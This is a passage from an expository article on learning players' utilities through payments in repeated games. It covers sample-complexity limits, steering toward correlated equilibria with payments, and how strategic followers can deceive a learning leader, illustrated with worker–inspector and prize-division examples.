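The number of runs grows with the number of joint actions, *M*. The general bound on the number of rounds is a polynomial in *M* and *C*, divided by *ε*². Zhang and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid either of two costs.

One limitation is the number of rounds needed to collect the information. If the players choose definite actions, the principal sees one of *M* joint actions each round, which gives at most log₂ *M* bits. Twenty players with two actions each have about ten million utility differences between them. At no more than 20 bits a round, learning them all to within 0.01 takes at least about three million rounds, or five weeks at one round a second. The actual algorithm is only guaranteed to finish within about 10²⁴ rounds, though Zhang and colleagues say they did not try to optimise this part of it.

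The other difficulty is that the players learn imperfectly. A player with utilities *u* and somewhat higher regret can behave exactly like a player with slightly different utilities and lower regret. The principal cannot tell the two apart until average regret has fallen below about 2*ε*, which takes at least *C*²/(4*ε*²) rounds. For *C* = 1 and *ε* = 0.01, that is 2,500 rounds.

Both limits apply to games with no known structure. If the principal knew the wage scheme, it would need to learn only a few numbers, no matter how many joint actions there were.

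The experiments are also expensive. In the 42-round example, the payments average 1 a round, as much as the difference between the two actions. For the worker, one unit is a full day's wage, so the principal would roughly double the worker's pay throughout the study and would pay the inspector as well. A better payment scheme cannot always avoid this expense. Zhang and colleagues describe games in which one player would normally take an action that makes everyone else indifferent. The principal has to pay that player in every round to reveal the others' preferences, so the total payment grows at least as fast as the number of rounds needed to study them.

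### Steering the players

A principal who has learned the differences can use them to steer the players towards an outcome it prefers. Zhang and colleagues define a correlated equilibrium with payments, in which the mediator can also promise to pay the players for following its recommendations. The principal looks for the equilibrium that maximises its own utility minus its expected payments. Once it knows the differences, it can find this equilibrium by solving a linear program.

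Suppose the principal wants the worker to work every day. Without inspections, shirking is better for the worker by 4, so the principal must pay 4 a day. A cheaper plan is to recommend an inspection on a random 40% of days without telling the worker which. The worker is then willing to work for no extra pay. The inspector would rather not inspect a worker who is sure to be working, so the principal must pay the inspector 2 on each day of inspection, or 0.8 a day on average. The principal would pay both slightly more than this to break ties and to allow for errors in its estimates.

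The principal can promise a player a large payment for obeying when the others disobey. This protects the player against the others' mistakes and costs the principal almost nothing, because the others usually obey and the payment is rarely due.

After a learning stage and a steering stage, the principal's average result approaches the best correlated equilibrium with payments. The proven bound on the shortfall shrinks like 1/*T*^(1/4), where *T* is the number of rounds, so halving it takes sixteen times as many rounds. Zhang and colleagues also show that some learning players can prevent any principal from doing better than this value in the long run, even if it knows the game from the start. Less careful learners may be easier to exploit. Lin and Chen give a case in which a principal that changes its strategy over time does much better than it could against a player who always responds optimally.

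### What the payments measure

The method assumes that each unit of money adds one unit of utility. If an extra unit of money is worth only half a unit of utility to the worker, the principal needs twice the payment to cancel the same preference, and will infer a difference of 12 instead of 6. This error doesn't matter if the principal only wants to know how the worker would respond to more payments, but it does if the principal wants to compare the worker's gains with the inspector's, because the payments measure what each would accept in money, not how much they value that money. If money becomes less valuable to a player as the payments grow, even the ratios between the inferred differences may be wrong.

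The method also assumes that utilities stay fixed throughout. If a worker gets tired, or starts to see work as something to do only for a bonus, there is no single set of utilities for the averages to approach. The assumption is easier to accept for software that bids in thousands of auctions a day than for a person who makes one choice a day.

### Players who mislead the observer

A player may act differently if it knows that somebody is learning from its behaviour. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that can be read as a proposal to divide a prize worth 1. The leader announces the probability that it, rather than the follower, will get the prize. The follower then accepts or refuses. If the follower refuses, the leader gets nothing and the follower gets 0.1 from elsewhere.

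An honest follower accepts any proposal that gives it at least a 10% chance of the prize. The leader learns this and keeps the prize 90% of the time. But if the follower refuses every proposal that gives it less than a 99% chance, the leader will conclude that refusing is worth 0.99 to the follower, and will keep the prize only 1% of the time. The follower's expected utility rises from 0.1 to 0.99, and the leader's falls from 0.9 to 0.01.

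The leader can't detect the deception by looking for inconsistent answers, because every answer fits a follower who really has the false utilities. Birmpas and colleagues prove that the follower can always compute the most profitable false utilities in polynomial time. The leader never ends up with less than it could guarantee itself whatever the follower did, but in this example that guarantee is zero.

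Shoppers can also mislead sellers. According to Amin and colleagues, Rachel Cummings, Federico Echenique and Adam Wierman showed that a merchant facing a strategic consumer can learn nothing unless the consumer's utility separates into independent parts.

The payment method rules out such behaviour by assuming low regret, but a player that anticipates the steering stage has a reason to violate that assumption. If the player whose utilities are 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B acts as if they were 0.2 and −0.2, the average payments approach 0.8 for A and 1.2 for B. To keep them there, the player has to choose each action about half the time, so it earns an average of 1 a round, as an honest player would. Its regret is 0.3 a round, because always choosing A would earn 1.3 at those payments. But the principal would cut the payment for A if the player always chose it, so the regret is not a real loss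 and the player gives up almost nothing by pretending.

A worker can gain later by exaggerating how much better shirking is without inspections. If the worker makes the difference look like 6 instead of 4, and the principal then pays for work without inspections, the worker will collect 6 a day. The low-regret assumption is plausible for players who respond to past earnings without considering how the principal will use what it learns. It is much less plausible for a few well-informed players with a lot at stake.

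A leader who expects deception can plan for it. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) looks for the leader's best policy when each follower imitates whichever other type benefits it most. Worst-case results may also understate how often learning succeeds. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions* (2025) finds that an uninformed leader can learn effectively against a fully informed follower in most but not all games.

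### The number that payments do not reveal

The four runs on the worker and the inspector do not reveal the value of output, *v*, even if both players are honest, because *v* still cancels from every comparison between inspecting and not inspecting, whichever action is paid for. Zhang and colleagues can therefore recover a game only up to strategic equivalence, which is also the limit with a fixed record.

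The observer could learn more by adding an action. Suppose the inspector can close the business for a payment, and closing is otherwise worth nothing to the inspector. If the two players would otherwise stay in their usual equilibrium, the inspector expects to earn 0.8*v* − 10 by remaining open, and will close only for more than that. An observer who gradually raised the offer would find this threshold at 2, and could work out that *v* is 15.
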